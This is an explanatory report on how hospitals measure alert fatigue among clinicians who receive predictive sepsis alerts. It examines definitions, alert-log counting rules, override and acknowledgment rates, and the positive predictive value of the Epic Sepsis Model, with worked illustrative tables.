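# Measuring alert fatigue in clinicians who receive predictive alerts

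## Predictive alerts and the meaning of alert fatigue

A predictive alert is a message that a hospital's computer system sends to clinicians when a statistical model's estimate of a patient's risk crosses a set threshold. The risk is usually of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, or of some other rapid deterioration. Hospitals run these models hoping that staff will reach the patient sooner. Most alerts lead to no action that anyone can see afterwards. Researchers and hospital staff often attribute this to alert fatigue, a loss of appropriate responsiveness to alerts caused by their number, repetition or irrelevance. But clinicians may also be looking at the patients and correctly judging that they are not septic. Measuring alert fatigue requires telling these two situations apart, starting with what passes between the model and the clinician.

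### One sepsis alert, from score to response

*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes a simple emergency department system. Staff enter data on a new patient as usual. Sixty minutes after the patient arrives, software passes the data collected so far to a model, which combines the findings into one probability. If that probability reaches 0.05, the system sends a page and an email to the charge nurse, who coordinates the department's nurses on that shift.

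The hospital's team chose 0.05 after reviewing three years of charts and considering individual cases, the false positive rate and sensitivity (the share of true cases that set off an alert). The investigators warn against reading this number simply as a one-in-twenty chance of sepsis, because they used a naive Bayes model, which treats each finding as independent evidence. A fast pulse and fast breathing often have the same cause, so such a model tends to count the same evidence twice and produce probabilities that are too extreme.

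A lower threshold catches more cases but also sends more false alarms, which lowers the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that fire on patients who have, or will develop, the condition. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026) recommends that hospitals consider beds and staff as well as the model's accuracy when they set the threshold. Clinicians interviewed for *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022) wanted a numeric probability but did not agree on a cutoff. Many felt they could act on a message that gave a patient an 80% chance of septic shock within 24 hours, a probability far above a threshold of 0.05.

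The message can take several forms. Interruptive alerts require the clinician to answer or close them before continuing to work. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision-Making Workflows* (2026) found that these were the most common form of alert in real deployments. Some hospitals instead show the score on a dashboard, rank patients on a worklist, attach a set of suggested orders or page a response team. *Alert to Action* (2023) describes a sepsis program at Ochsner Health that sorted patients into four risk categories and showed interruptive alerts only for the top two, expressly to reduce alert fatigue.

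Suppose the charge nurse is paged about a 70-year-old man with a cough and a pulse of 110. She may not see the page because she is busy with another patient. She may open it and leave an acknowledgment, which records that someone saw the alert. She may examine him at the bedside and conclude that he has only a chest infection. Or she may call a physician, who orders blood cultures and antibiotics. If the alert had appeared on a screen, she could also have dismissed it by closing it or ticking a box to say that it did not apply. An override is any response in which the clinician does not take the suggested action. It includes the dismissal, the unread page and, under many counting rules, the bedside visit, which can leave the same record as an unread page.

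An override is appropriate if a reviewer later reads the chart and finds that the nurse's decision was clinically justified by what she knew at the time. Researchers also time responses. Dwell time is the number of seconds an alert stays on the screen before it is closed, and response latency is the time from when the alert fires to a defined response, such as an evaluation or a first dose of antibiotic.

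### How predictive alerts differ from drug-safety alerts

Much of this vocabulary comes from drug-safety alerts, which appear while a physician is entering a prescription and warn of an overdose, a duplicate order or an interaction between two drugs. The physician can look up the basis for such an alert. It reaches the person making the decision as they make it, and the suggested action is normally clear, which is to change or cancel the order. Even so, an override is hard to interpret. *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009) points out that a physician who confirms the order despite the alert may still have responded to it by reconsidering the balance of benefit and risk, increasing monitoring, or telling the patient which symptoms to report.

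A predictive alert conveys a probability, often without a single recommended action. The nurse can reasonably repeat the vital signs, send blood to the laboratory, call a physician, or look again in an hour. It also takes time to learn whether the alert was right. In the children's hospital system described in *Accurate prediction of sepsis from pediatric emergency department to PICU* (2025), alerts in high-risk cases preceded treatment by up to 10.41 hours. Sometimes nobody ever finds out. If antibiotics given at noon stop an infection that would have become sepsis by evening, the chart will show a patient who never had sepsis and an alert that looks false.

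Older rule-based sepsis alerts fall in between. The hospital described in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) had used a pop-up that fired when a patient met at least two criteria for systemic inflammation and one for organ dysfunction. A clinician could check that rule against the chart in a minute. The hospital later adopted a machine learning system, whose calculations clinicians can't check this way at the bedside.

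A clinician might also reasonably ignore a predictive alert because it gives them no new information. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), a commentary, reports that the sepsis model sold by Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records, identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. That fell to 63% when testers restricted the model to data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they restricted it to data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A physician who has already ordered the culture learns little from a later alert.

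Researchers have also drawn on studies of "alarm fatigue", the term used for bedside monitors. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, distinguish monitor alarms from alerts and group alerts from predictive models with other decision-support alerts. A monitor alarm signals a patient's current state or a fault in the device, and staff respond to, configure and escalate it differently from an alert. Findings about alarms can suggest what to look for in responses to predictive alerts, but researchers need to check whether they apply.

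### A cause, a behavior or a mental state

Writers use "alert fatigue" to mean a cause, a behavior or a state of mind, and sometimes combine these meanings. A short primer from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes clinicians who become desensitized (a state) because of the number of alerts (a cause) and as a result ignore warnings (a behavior). The primer adds that most alerts are clinically inconsequential and that clinicians should ignore them in most cases, which implies that much of this behavior is correct.

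The number of alerts may not predict how clinicians respond, although it is an attractive measure of fatigue because software can count it. *Alarm system management* (Rayo and Moffatt-Bruce, 2015) reviewed the evidence on alarms and found no support for the total alarm rate as a direct influence on response. Response was most often associated with informativeness, the proportion of alarms that correctly convey a specific event and how hazardous it is, which ranged from 1% to 20% across health care. Some developers of predictive alerts now avoid equating alert counts with fatigue. *Simulation-Based Development, Stress Testing, and External Physiological Benchmarking* (Alharbi, 2026) compared warning methods for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, on simulated patients. One method produced 1.060 false alerts a day and another 0.456. Alharbi calls these figures a measure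 of burden and declines to call them a measure of fatigue.

Behavioral definitions are the most common in studies of drug-safety alerts. Légat and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, quote one that refers to "declining physician responsiveness to a particular type of alert" with repeated exposure. AHRQ's summary of *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2016) equates fatigue with clinicians' tendency to ignore repeated alerts, without requiring that responsiveness decline. More recently, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) defined fatigue as a single construct that combines elevated override rates with a drift from deliberate to automatic thinking.

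Van der Sijs found only one definition of alert fatigue to use in her research. It was by Peterson, who called it a mental state that results from too many alerts consuming time and mental energy. She replaced "too many alerts" with alerts that consume too much time and mental energy, because the quality of alerts matters as well as their number. She also changed Peterson's "ignored" to "unjustifiably overridden", because a physician who half-reads an alert and misapplies a rule has also failed to attend to it, and may still prescribe the right thing by luck. Her definition is more careful than Peterson's, but it still combines the mental state with a cause and a consequence.

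Research on monitor alarms has a similar problem with definitions. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications for a common definition and found that many gave none, or only a loose description. The review's working definition is a sequence that starts with repeated exposure to alarms, continues with sensory overload, emotional strain and desensitization or reduced responsiveness, and ends in delayed or inadequate responses.

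### How fatigue might work

Researchers have proposed three mechanisms for alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, describe two of them in testable form. The first is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive so much information that they lack the time or attention to separate useful alerts from useless ones. If so, acceptance should fall as patients become more complex, as alerts per visit increase and as more of the alerts are uninformative. The second is desensitization, in which repeated exposure to the same alert weakens the response to it. If so, the response to a new alert should be strongest soon after launch and then steadily decline, even if nothing else in the clinician's day has changed.

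The remedy for overload is fewer uninformative alerts or lighter work, while the remedy for desensitization is to retire old alerts or change how they look. In practice, overload and desensitization are hard to tell apart. A sepsis score that hovers around its threshold can trigger the same alert about the same patient several times in a shift. Ancker and colleagues treated repeats for one patient as probably uninformative, and so as a source of overload, but another investigator could interpret a weak response to those repeats as desensitization.

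Distrust is the third mechanism. Michels and colleagues describe a "crying wolf" effect, in which frequent false alarms reduce confidence in a system until staff ignore even real alarms. Unlike the other two mechanisms, distrust may be well founded. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, in which people tend to respond to a signal about as often as responding is useful. A nurse who has learned that one sepsis alert in ten is real, and who acts on about one in ten, has an accurate belief about the alert. It seems odd to call that fatigue, although she will miss patients if she cannot tell which alerts are real.

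Any of these mechanisms may carry over from one type of alert to another. Légat and colleagues note that fatigue from one type may lower responsiveness to others. A hospital that counts only sepsis alerts may therefore miss most of what causes alert fatigue in its physicians, who also close drug warnings all day.

### Why the definition cannot also be the explanation

Ancker and colleagues remark that fatigue is blamed for high override rates although nobody has defined it well. Under a behavioral definition, where fatigue means ignoring alerts, it can't explain why clinicians ignore them. For example, nurses on two wards might each override nine in ten sepsis alerts. On one ward, they check each patient and are nearly always right to override. On the other, they have stopped opening the alerts. The definition treats both wards as equally fatigued, so it can't help the hospital decide whether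 it needs a better model or a different way of reaching its nurses.

*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) opens with a common definition of alert fatigue as "alert dismissals due to excessive or irrelevant alerts". Because this definition includes the cause of the dismissal, nobody can count a case without already knowing why the clinician dismissed the alert, which is what the count was meant to help establish.

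Defining alert fatigue as a mental state avoids circularity, because inattention and overrides can each occur without the other, but the definition then requires a way to measure that state. For drug-safety alerts, van der Sijs proposed looking for high alert and override rates, physicians' complaints about problems such as irrelevant or unclear alerts, and overrides of important alerts that neither the physician nor an expert panel can justify. These data are worth collecting, but they all concern the supposed causes or effects of fatigue, so the mental state itself still has to be inferred.

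People often infer fatigue from low acknowledgment rates even more quickly when the alerts are predictive. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this as much to fatigue and workflow burden as to model failure. That may well be right, but almost any mix of these causes could produce a 13% rate.

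Ray and colleagues looked for standard operational definitions of alert fatigue, meaning explicit criteria for deciding whether it is present. They searched three databases up to 2024 for systematic reviews of alerts directed at clinicians, assuming that such reviews would contain these definitions. One of the 22 reviews they included had such a definition, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue. They then tallied every alert-related metric they could find.

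| Metric | Reviews reporting it (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Alert quantity | 12 |
| Override rate | 10 |
| Acceptance rate | 10 |
| PPV or appropriateness of alerts | 7 |
| Sensitivity | 6 |
| Appropriateness of overrides | 3 |
| Response time | 2 |

The numbers are approximate because Ray and colleagues did not check how much the reviews overlapped in their primary studies. Even so, the metrics that are easiest to collect clearly dominate, and the appropriateness of overrides, the metric that comes closest to separating fatigue from judgment, is rarely reported. Reporting is worse for predictive alerts. Judging by their titles, six of the 22 reviews concern sepsis, deterioration or predictive models. Three of those six report how often clinicians accepted or overrode the alerts, and none reports response time or whether the overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue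 as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, but acknowledge that this measure is still untested.

Ray and colleagues also argue that fatigued clinicians would override all types of alert at similar rates. Nanji and colleagues (2014), studying medication alerts for outpatients, had found that drug interaction alerts drew the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides. Ray and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that clinicians misjudge interaction alerts in particular, or that those alerts are poorly designed. Their argument depends on discrimination, meaning how well a clinician's responses separate alerts that deserve action from alerts that do not. It works only where the alerts differ in whether they deserve action, because a clinician should override equally worthless alerts at similar rates.

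One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said that the hospital's record system produced no effective alerts, "so we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". This clinician would look the same in an alert log as a colleague who was too worn down to read the alerts. To conclude that clinicians are fatigued, researchers would therefore need evidence that they ignore alerts because they are worn down, and not because they doubt that the alerts are useful.

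## Counting overrides, dismissals and acknowledgments in alert logs

Most hospitals that suspect alert fatigue look first at the alert log, because the record system keeps it automatically and it covers every clinician on every shift. An analyst can calculate an override rate from the log within minutes, but the rate depends heavily on what the analyst chooses to count.

### What the record stores

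When an alert fires, the record system saves the time, the patient, the name of the alert and the user who received it. If the user responds, the system also saves the button they pressed and any reason they typed. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) could also sort the Mayo Clinic's alerts by hospital, department, the user's role and how the alert appeared.

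Typed reasons vary in quality. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* (Douthit, Musser and colleagues, 2020) reports entries such as "." and "123" in the log of a reminder at Duke Health, although these made up less than 1% of the text responses. Sincere reasons can be unhelpful too. When prescribers at six Veterans Affairs medical centers overrode drug interaction alerts, they rarely gave reasons that were useful to the pharmacists checking the orders.

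The log may also contain alerts that nobody saw. The Mayo Clinic's hospitals recorded about 51 million alert events in the first half of 2023, and 92.7% of them came from alerts that were passive or never appeared on a screen. Hospitals create some of these rows on purpose. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026), a clinical lead at Brigham and Women's Hospital says that new alerts usually run silently for a few weeks before release. An analyst who leaves such rows in will count clinicians as ignoring alerts they never received.

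Orders placed after an alert have their own timestamps, so the analyst has to match them to the alert. This is easy for a drug-safety alert, which concerns a particular order. A predictive alert usually has no order attached, so the analyst must choose which later actions count as a response (such as a blood culture, an antibiotic or new vital signs) and how many hours after the alert to look for them.

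### Four rates

The basic formulas all divide by the number of alerts shown to users:

- Acceptance rate = alerts on which the clinician took the suggested action ÷ alerts shown
- Override rate = alerts on which the clinician did not take the suggested action ÷ alerts shown
- Acknowledgment rate = alerts with any recorded sign that someone saw them ÷ alerts shown
- Rate of action within a window = alerts followed by a chosen action within a set number of hours ÷ alerts shown

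With these formulas, the acceptance and override rates add up to 100%. Al Wahsh and colleagues instead count an alert as overridden only if the user neither accepted nor acknowledged it. A nurse who acknowledges a sepsis alert and then does nothing has therefore overridden it by the formula above but not by theirs.

The rate of action depends on how long after an alert an order still counts as a response. A longer window includes slower responses, but it also includes orders that the physician would have written anyway. If an alert fires five times before one blood culture, the analyst also has to decide whether to count the culture as a response to all five alerts or only the last.

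### One invented log under nine counting rules

Suppose a sepsis alert appears as a banner on the patient's chart, with buttons marked "Open sepsis orders", "Seen" and "Does not apply". The banner does not interrupt, so a nurse can leave it unanswered. One night it fires 20 times, for five patients under three nurses' care.

| Patient | Nurse | Firings | No answer | "Does not apply" | "Seen" | "Open sepsis orders" |
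|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 20 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 3 |

Each patient's alerts all occur within two hours. For patients 1 and 4, the nurse opens the sepsis orders only at the last alert. Whenever a nurse opens the orders, a physician signs them within an hour. Patient 2's nurse goes to the bedside and phones the physician, who uses the regular order screen to order cultures and antibiotics within an hour of the first alert.

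| Counting rule | Calculation | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| All firings not accepted | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| Firings neither accepted nor marked "Seen" | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Firings not accepted, leaving out unanswered ones | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| Firings with no click of any kind | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| Dismissals only | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Patients whose first alert was not accepted | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Patients with no accepted alert all night | 2 of 5 | 40% |
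| Average of the nurses' own rates | 92%, 86% and 0% | 59% |
| Patients with no sepsis orders within three hours of the first alert | 1 of 5 | 20% |

The rate ranges from 20% to 85% depending on the rule, although the nurses' actions are the same in every case. The second and fourth rules are both reasonable readings of the Mayo formula and differ only in whether pressing "Does not apply" counts as acknowledging the alert.

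Patient 1 accounts for seven of the 17 overrides in the first row, but for none once the analyst merges the night's alerts into one episode. The average across nurses has a different weakness, because it gives nurse C, who received one alert, the same weight as nurse A, who received 12. Still, fatigue affects clinicians, so a study of it needs a rate for each clinician, based on enough alerts to be stable. Rates per patient are better for checking whether any patient was missed.

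Pooling different alerts also distorts the override rate. At the Mayo Clinic, 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. Clinicians overrode those 11 about 95% of the time and the rest about 75%. The 11 included reminders to verify allergies and complete transfusion paperwork, so a hospital-wide rate there would be a poor measure of how clinicians respond to a sepsis alert. Xie and colleagues advise managers not to rely on a single override rate, and to track exposure, response times and reasons for overriding as well.

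### When repeats change the rate

Repeat firings can sharply lower an alert's click rate even when staff click just as often per patient. Douthit and colleagues studied a reminder at Duke Health that asked outpatient staff to record how each patient preferred to learn. In February 2020, Duke added a yellow banner that stayed visible as staff moved around the chart. The reminder fired 257,446 times on 211,756 patients in the 19 weeks before the change, and 850,535 times on 173,346 patients in the 19 weeks after. Staff clicked its link 0.67 times per patient in both periods, but clicks per 100 firings fell from about 55 to about 14. An analyst who saw only the per-firing rate might conclude that staff had stopped responding. Douthit and colleagues suspect that many of the extra firings came from the chart refreshing as users moved through it.

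Counting choices also affect a model's measured accuracy, which matters when someone compares an override rate with a PPV. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, the PPV was 13% to 26% across four health systems when each hospital stay counted once. It was 2% to 4% when each score counted separately and sepsis had to follow within four hours. The four-hour limit caused most of that drop, because the PPV was again between 13% and 26% when each score counted separately over the whole stay. Comparing an override rate per firing with a PPV per stay would therefore be a mistake if staff want to know whether the patient will become septic in the next few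 hours.

Many hospitals mute repeats for some hours after an alert. This lowers the count, but it also keeps alerts that might have needed a response out of the log. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) modeled muting for the Epic model and found that its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks septic patients above others, fell to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. This is probably because patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alert, which then mutes the alerts closer to the event. Merging repeats during the analysis avoids this problem because the log keeps the original rows.

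Software can also increase the number of repeat alerts. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* (2024) describes an alert in the pediatric intensive care unit at Mott Children's Hospital that kept firing unless the nurse completed a second screening form exactly as designed. A nurse who examined the child but didn't finish the form would receive more alerts, and counting every firing separately could record each one as another override.

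### Measures of alert burden

Override rates describe how clinicians respond to alerts, while burden measures describe how many alerts they receive. Burden measures need a denominator because the number of patients changes. Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, reports that sepsis alerts from the Epic model jumped early in the pandemic even though patient numbers had fallen. The rise in the raw count therefore understated the rise in alerts per patient.

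The alert-to-patient ratio divides firings by the number of different patients. At Duke, the totals give a ratio of 1.22 before the banner and 4.91 after it (Douthit and colleagues report 1.12 and 4.92). The ratio measures only exposure to alerts, though Douthit and colleagues used it as a stand-in for alert fatigue. It also ignores length of stay, which matters for predictive alerts because a three-week stay gives the model many more chances to fire. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* (2026) instead used alerts per patient-day and plotted this figure against the share of deteriorations that had an alert in the previous 24 hours, so that a hospital could see how many extra alerts it would have to accept to catch more cases.

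Researchers compared four denominators using the interruptive alerts that six pediatric health systems logged from 2016 to 2019.

| Measure | Lowest system | Highest system |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per patient encounter | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Alerts per inpatient-day | 0.22 | 1.06 |
| Alerts per 100 orders | 0.98 | 17.42 |
| Alerts per clinician per day logged in | 0.08 | 3.34 |

The highest figure was about five times the lowest per inpatient-day and about 40 times the lowest per clinician-day. The systems ranked similarly on all four measures, but within a single system, the choice of measure substantially changed which types of clinician and which care settings seemed to have the heaviest burden. For example, a nurse who writes few orders may have a high alert rate per 100 orders but a low rate per day. Orders are a natural denominator for drug-safety alerts because each alert arises from an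 order. Clinician-days are probably better for sepsis alerts because they most closely reflect the alerts one person handles on a shift.

### Acknowledgment without action

When a nurse acknowledges a sepsis alert and no order follows, she may have clicked only to clear the screen. One clinician told Khan and Schnipper that people entering orders quickly for several patients might click through an alert because they are paying less attention. Most people mean this behavior when they talk about alert fatigue.

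Another clinician in the same study described an alert that asked whether something was a problem. After answering yes and signing, the clinician had to go back to an earlier screen to fix it. Someone who agrees with such an alert but gets called away before finding the right screen leaves the same record as someone who never read it.

The nurse may also have decided to wait. At Mott, routine respiratory therapy set off about 15% of the sepsis alerts. A nurse who knows that a child has just had a treatment can sensibly let the child settle and check again in half an hour. An analyst who counts only antibiotics and cultures as action will miss this decision. To find it, the analyst should also count repeat observations, since the decision might show up as vital signs taken earlier than scheduled. Drug-safety logs have less of this problem, because the physician must do something with the order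 on the screen.

The nurse may also have handed the problem to someone else. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision-Making Workflows* describes some sepsis alerts that let nurses page residents, pharmacists and charge nurses to meet at the bedside. The nurse's entry ends with the acknowledgment, and any antibiotic order appears under the resident's name. To find that order, an analyst has to match alerts to orders by patient rather than by user. If the nurse tells the resident in the corridor and the resident examines the patient but orders nothing, the log may record neither the conversation nor the examination.

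An alert can have a high override rate without fatigue if it reaches people who cannot yet act on it. At the Mayo Clinic, the alert with the most overrides was for new inpatients whose home medications nobody had verified. It fired 303,166 times in six months, and users took no action 99% of the time. The hospital's expert panel explained that pharmacists and physicians share the task of verifying medications, and that the alert fires when a physician opens the task before the pharmacist has finished.

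A hospital could distinguish some of these cases by offering different buttons, such as "will recheck in an hour" and "have told the physician". Busy staff might still press whichever button is nearest, so the hospital would need to check the responses against later observations and orders.

### Action without a click

The opposite error is to count an alert as overridden when the clinician acted on it without using its buttons. In the invented log, patient 2 was treated as quickly as one could hope after an alert, but under most counting rules the case is a series of overrides. This is a particular risk with predictive alerts, because the useful response is often to go to the bedside and then enter orders through the ordinary order screen.

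Treatment may also have begun before the alert. The Mott alerts often fired after the bedside clinicians had identified severe sepsis. An analyst who counts only treatment given after the alert will miss the earlier antibiotics and record inaction. The analyst can prevent this mistake by also checking the few hours before the alert and reporting patients treated in that period separately.

Clicks can also overstate action. At Duke, clicks per patient on the reminder's link held steady, but the average share of learning assessments that staff completed fell from 58% to 40%. The pandemic began soon after the redesign, so the banner may have had little to do with the fall. Even so, the difference shows that opened and completed forms need to be counted separately.

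### The 49 to 96 percent range

Articles about alert fatigue often say that clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts. The range comes from a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues and covers only drug-safety alerts. They searched for papers from 1980 to 2004 and found 17 on the subject, nine of which gave numbers. None of the nine covered alerts that predict sepsis or other deterioration.

The 49% and 96% override rates are for quite different alerts. In a five-year study at a Boston teaching hospital, the rate for warnings about definite drug allergies ranged from 49% to 73%. The 96% rate is for drug interactions of medium severity in primary care. Some rates were lower; physicians at one hospital overrode 27% of the most serious overdose warnings, and a Montreal study found rates of 35% for interactions and 43% for contraindications. Van der Sijs and her colleagues thought the Montreal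 rates were low because the study had put some of these warnings into a separate "toxicity" category.

The review counted an alert as overridden if the physician neither canceled nor changed the order, even if they arranged extra monitoring. Analysts cannot apply this definition directly to a sepsis alert, which usually has no order to cancel.

Later writers sometimes drop these limits. Khan and Schnipper write that clinicians ignore interruptive alerts at rates as high as 96%, which is apparently the same figure. Their version covers all interruptive alerts and uses "ignoring" instead of "overriding".

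There is also no agreed level at which an override rate becomes too high. Van der Sijs notes that Bates and colleagues proposed a maximum of 40% without explaining the figure. An information systems specialist at Brigham and Women's told Khan and Schnipper that an alert accepted even 20% of the time was "a really good" one. That alert would have an override rate of 80%, twice the proposed maximum.

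### The 13 percent acknowledgment figure

The best-known figure for how clinicians respond to the Epic Sepsis Model, a 13% acknowledgment rate, is less well sourced than its citations suggest. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, attributes the rate partly to alert fatigue and cites *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024). The text of that article contains no acknowledgment rate, and the study did not test the Epic Sepsis Model. It compared six scores for general deterioration in 362,926 hospital stays at Yale New Haven Health. One was another Epic product, the Epic Deterioration Index, which may explain the confusion.

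The Epic Sepsis Model fired over 140,000 times across Yale New Haven Health in the first ten months of 2023, and staff acknowledged 13% of the alerts, according to AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024). The recap summarizes a talk by Jennifer Johnson, a critical care nurse practitioner at Yale New Haven Health and a co-author of the Edelson article. Johnson was well placed to know her own hospitals' data, but AgileMD sells eCART, the competing model that Yale New Haven adopted, so it has an interest in making the Epic model look bad. Sepsis Alliance's announcement of the webinar, *Evaluation and Implementation of AI Powered Solutions for Sepsis* (2024), lists AgileMD as the sponsor and the company's co-founder, Dana Edelson, as the moderator.

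Taken at face value, the figure means that about 460 alerts fired each day and staff acknowledged about 60 of them. The recap does not define "acknowledged", which could mean pressing a particular button or responding in any way. It also omits how many patients the alerts concerned, whether repeats counted separately, whether the alerts interrupted the user and how many were correct. Staff may have treated many of these patients without touching the alert, or acknowledged alerts and done nothing more.

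The recap contrasts the 13% with the response to eCART. Nurses opened the recommended pathway and completed a sepsis screen, a worry assessment or both for over 90% of patients with raised eCART scores. That figure is a share of patients, while the 13% is a share of alerts. If every patient had set off eight sepsis alerts and staff had acknowledged one of them, the acknowledgment rate would be 12.5% per alert and 100% per patient. Yale New Haven's nurses may well have responded far better to eCART, but these two percentages don't show how much better.

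## Why a high override rate can reflect sound judgment

Imagine a clinician who always knows which alerts are true. If she acts on those and no others, the share of alerts she acts on equals the PPV, and she overrides the rest:

Override rate with perfect knowledge = 1 − PPV

At a PPV of 12%, a clinician who judges every alert correctly overrides 88% of them, a rate that could look like severe fatigue in an alert log. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a UK study of nurses as evidence of fatigue. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift had a higher override rate, and reported a greater loss of vigilance, than those who received fewer than 10. The reported loss of vigilance does suggest fatigue, but the higher override rate alone doesn't, because a careful nurse would also have overridden a larger share of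 alerts if the extra ones were less often true.

### How often the Epic Sepsis Model is right

The 12% figure comes from a 2021 test of the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model at the University of Michigan. The model alerted in 6,971 of 38,455 hospitalizations, and the patient had sepsis in 843 of those 6,971. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Malcom quotes one of the researchers as saying that staff would need to evaluate eight people to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

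The PPV is low partly because the model ranks patients poorly and partly because sepsis is uncommon:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who set off no alert, was 83% at Michigan. The other 17% still produced most of the alerts, because patients without sepsis outnumbered septic patients by 14 to one.

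Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients in four health systems, setting each to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and the second version had the higher PPV in all four. It ranked patients best at MetroHealth in Cleveland, with an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University. But its PPV was 20% at MetroHealth and 26% in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. A clinician who overrode every false alert and no true ones would therefore override 80% of alerts at MetroHealth and 74% in Oregon, even though the model ranks patients better at MetroHealth.

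The PPV also depends on what counts as a true alert. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested the first version in two county emergency departments in Houston. Of the 7,183 visits with an alert, 31% involved sepsis, but the PPV was 7.6% when only sepsis within a six-hour window counted. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) ran the second version silently at Mass General Brigham and compared three definitions: Sepsis-3, which is common in research; SEP-1, which US hospitals use for quality reporting; and the Adult Sepsis Event, which was designed for public health surveillance. The table also includes the second version's results at Tufts Medicine, from *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

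| Version and site | What counts as a true alert | PPV | Override rate with perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Michigan | Sepsis during the stay | 12% | 88% |
| 1, Houston | Sepsis during the visit | 31% | 69% |
| 1, Houston | Sepsis within six hours | 7.6% | 92% |
| 1, four health systems | Sepsis during the stay | 7–14% | 86–93% |
| 2, the same four systems | Sepsis during the stay | 13–26% | 74–87% |
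| 2, the same four systems | Each high score, sepsis within 12 hours | 3–5% | 95–97% |
| 2, Tufts | Sepsis during the stay | 14.5% | 86% |
| 2, Tufts | Each high score, sepsis within eight hours | 4% | 96% |
| 2, Mass General Brigham | Sepsis-3 | 11.4% | 89% |
| 2, Mass General Brigham | SEP-1 | 6.8% | 93% |
| 2, Mass General Brigham | Adult Sepsis Event | 5.9% | 94% |

The newer model is better, but a clinician with perfect knowledge would still override most of its alerts. Dutta and colleagues found that the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, never rose above 50%, even at cutoffs so strict that few patients reached them.

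Fatigue can lower these measured PPVs and make the overrides it causes look justified. Under Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, a patient counts as septic only if someone ordered cultures and antibiotics. If a worn-out nurse ignores an alert about a septic patient and nobody treats him for infection, the analysis will count the alert as false and the override as correct. Wong and colleagues also point out the opposite risk, that an alert may prompt the orders that later make it count as true.

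### Two clinicians with the same override rate

Two clinicians can override the same share of alerts and treat their patients very differently. Suppose each receives 1,000 alerts, of which 120 are true. Clinician A examines her patients and acts on 108 of the true alerts and 44 of the false ones. Clinician B also acts on 152 alerts but picks them at random.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
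| True alerts acted on | 108 | 18 |
| True alerts overridden | 12 | 102 |
| False alerts acted on | 44 | 134 |
| False alerts overridden | 836 | 746 |
| Override rate | 84.8% | 84.8% |

When clinician A acts on an alert, the patient has sepsis 71% of the time, compared with 12% for clinician B, which is the same as for alerts picked at random. The override rate doesn't reflect this difference because it counts overrides of true and false alerts together.

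Real action rates are just as hard to interpret. *Alert to Action* reports that clinicians at Ochsner Health acted on 8.7% of sepsis alerts in March 2022 and 12.2% that September, which put Ochsner in the top tenth of Epic's customers. The rise could mean that staff were better at choosing which alerts to act on, that the alerts had improved, or just that staff were clicking more often.

### Discrimination and the response criterion

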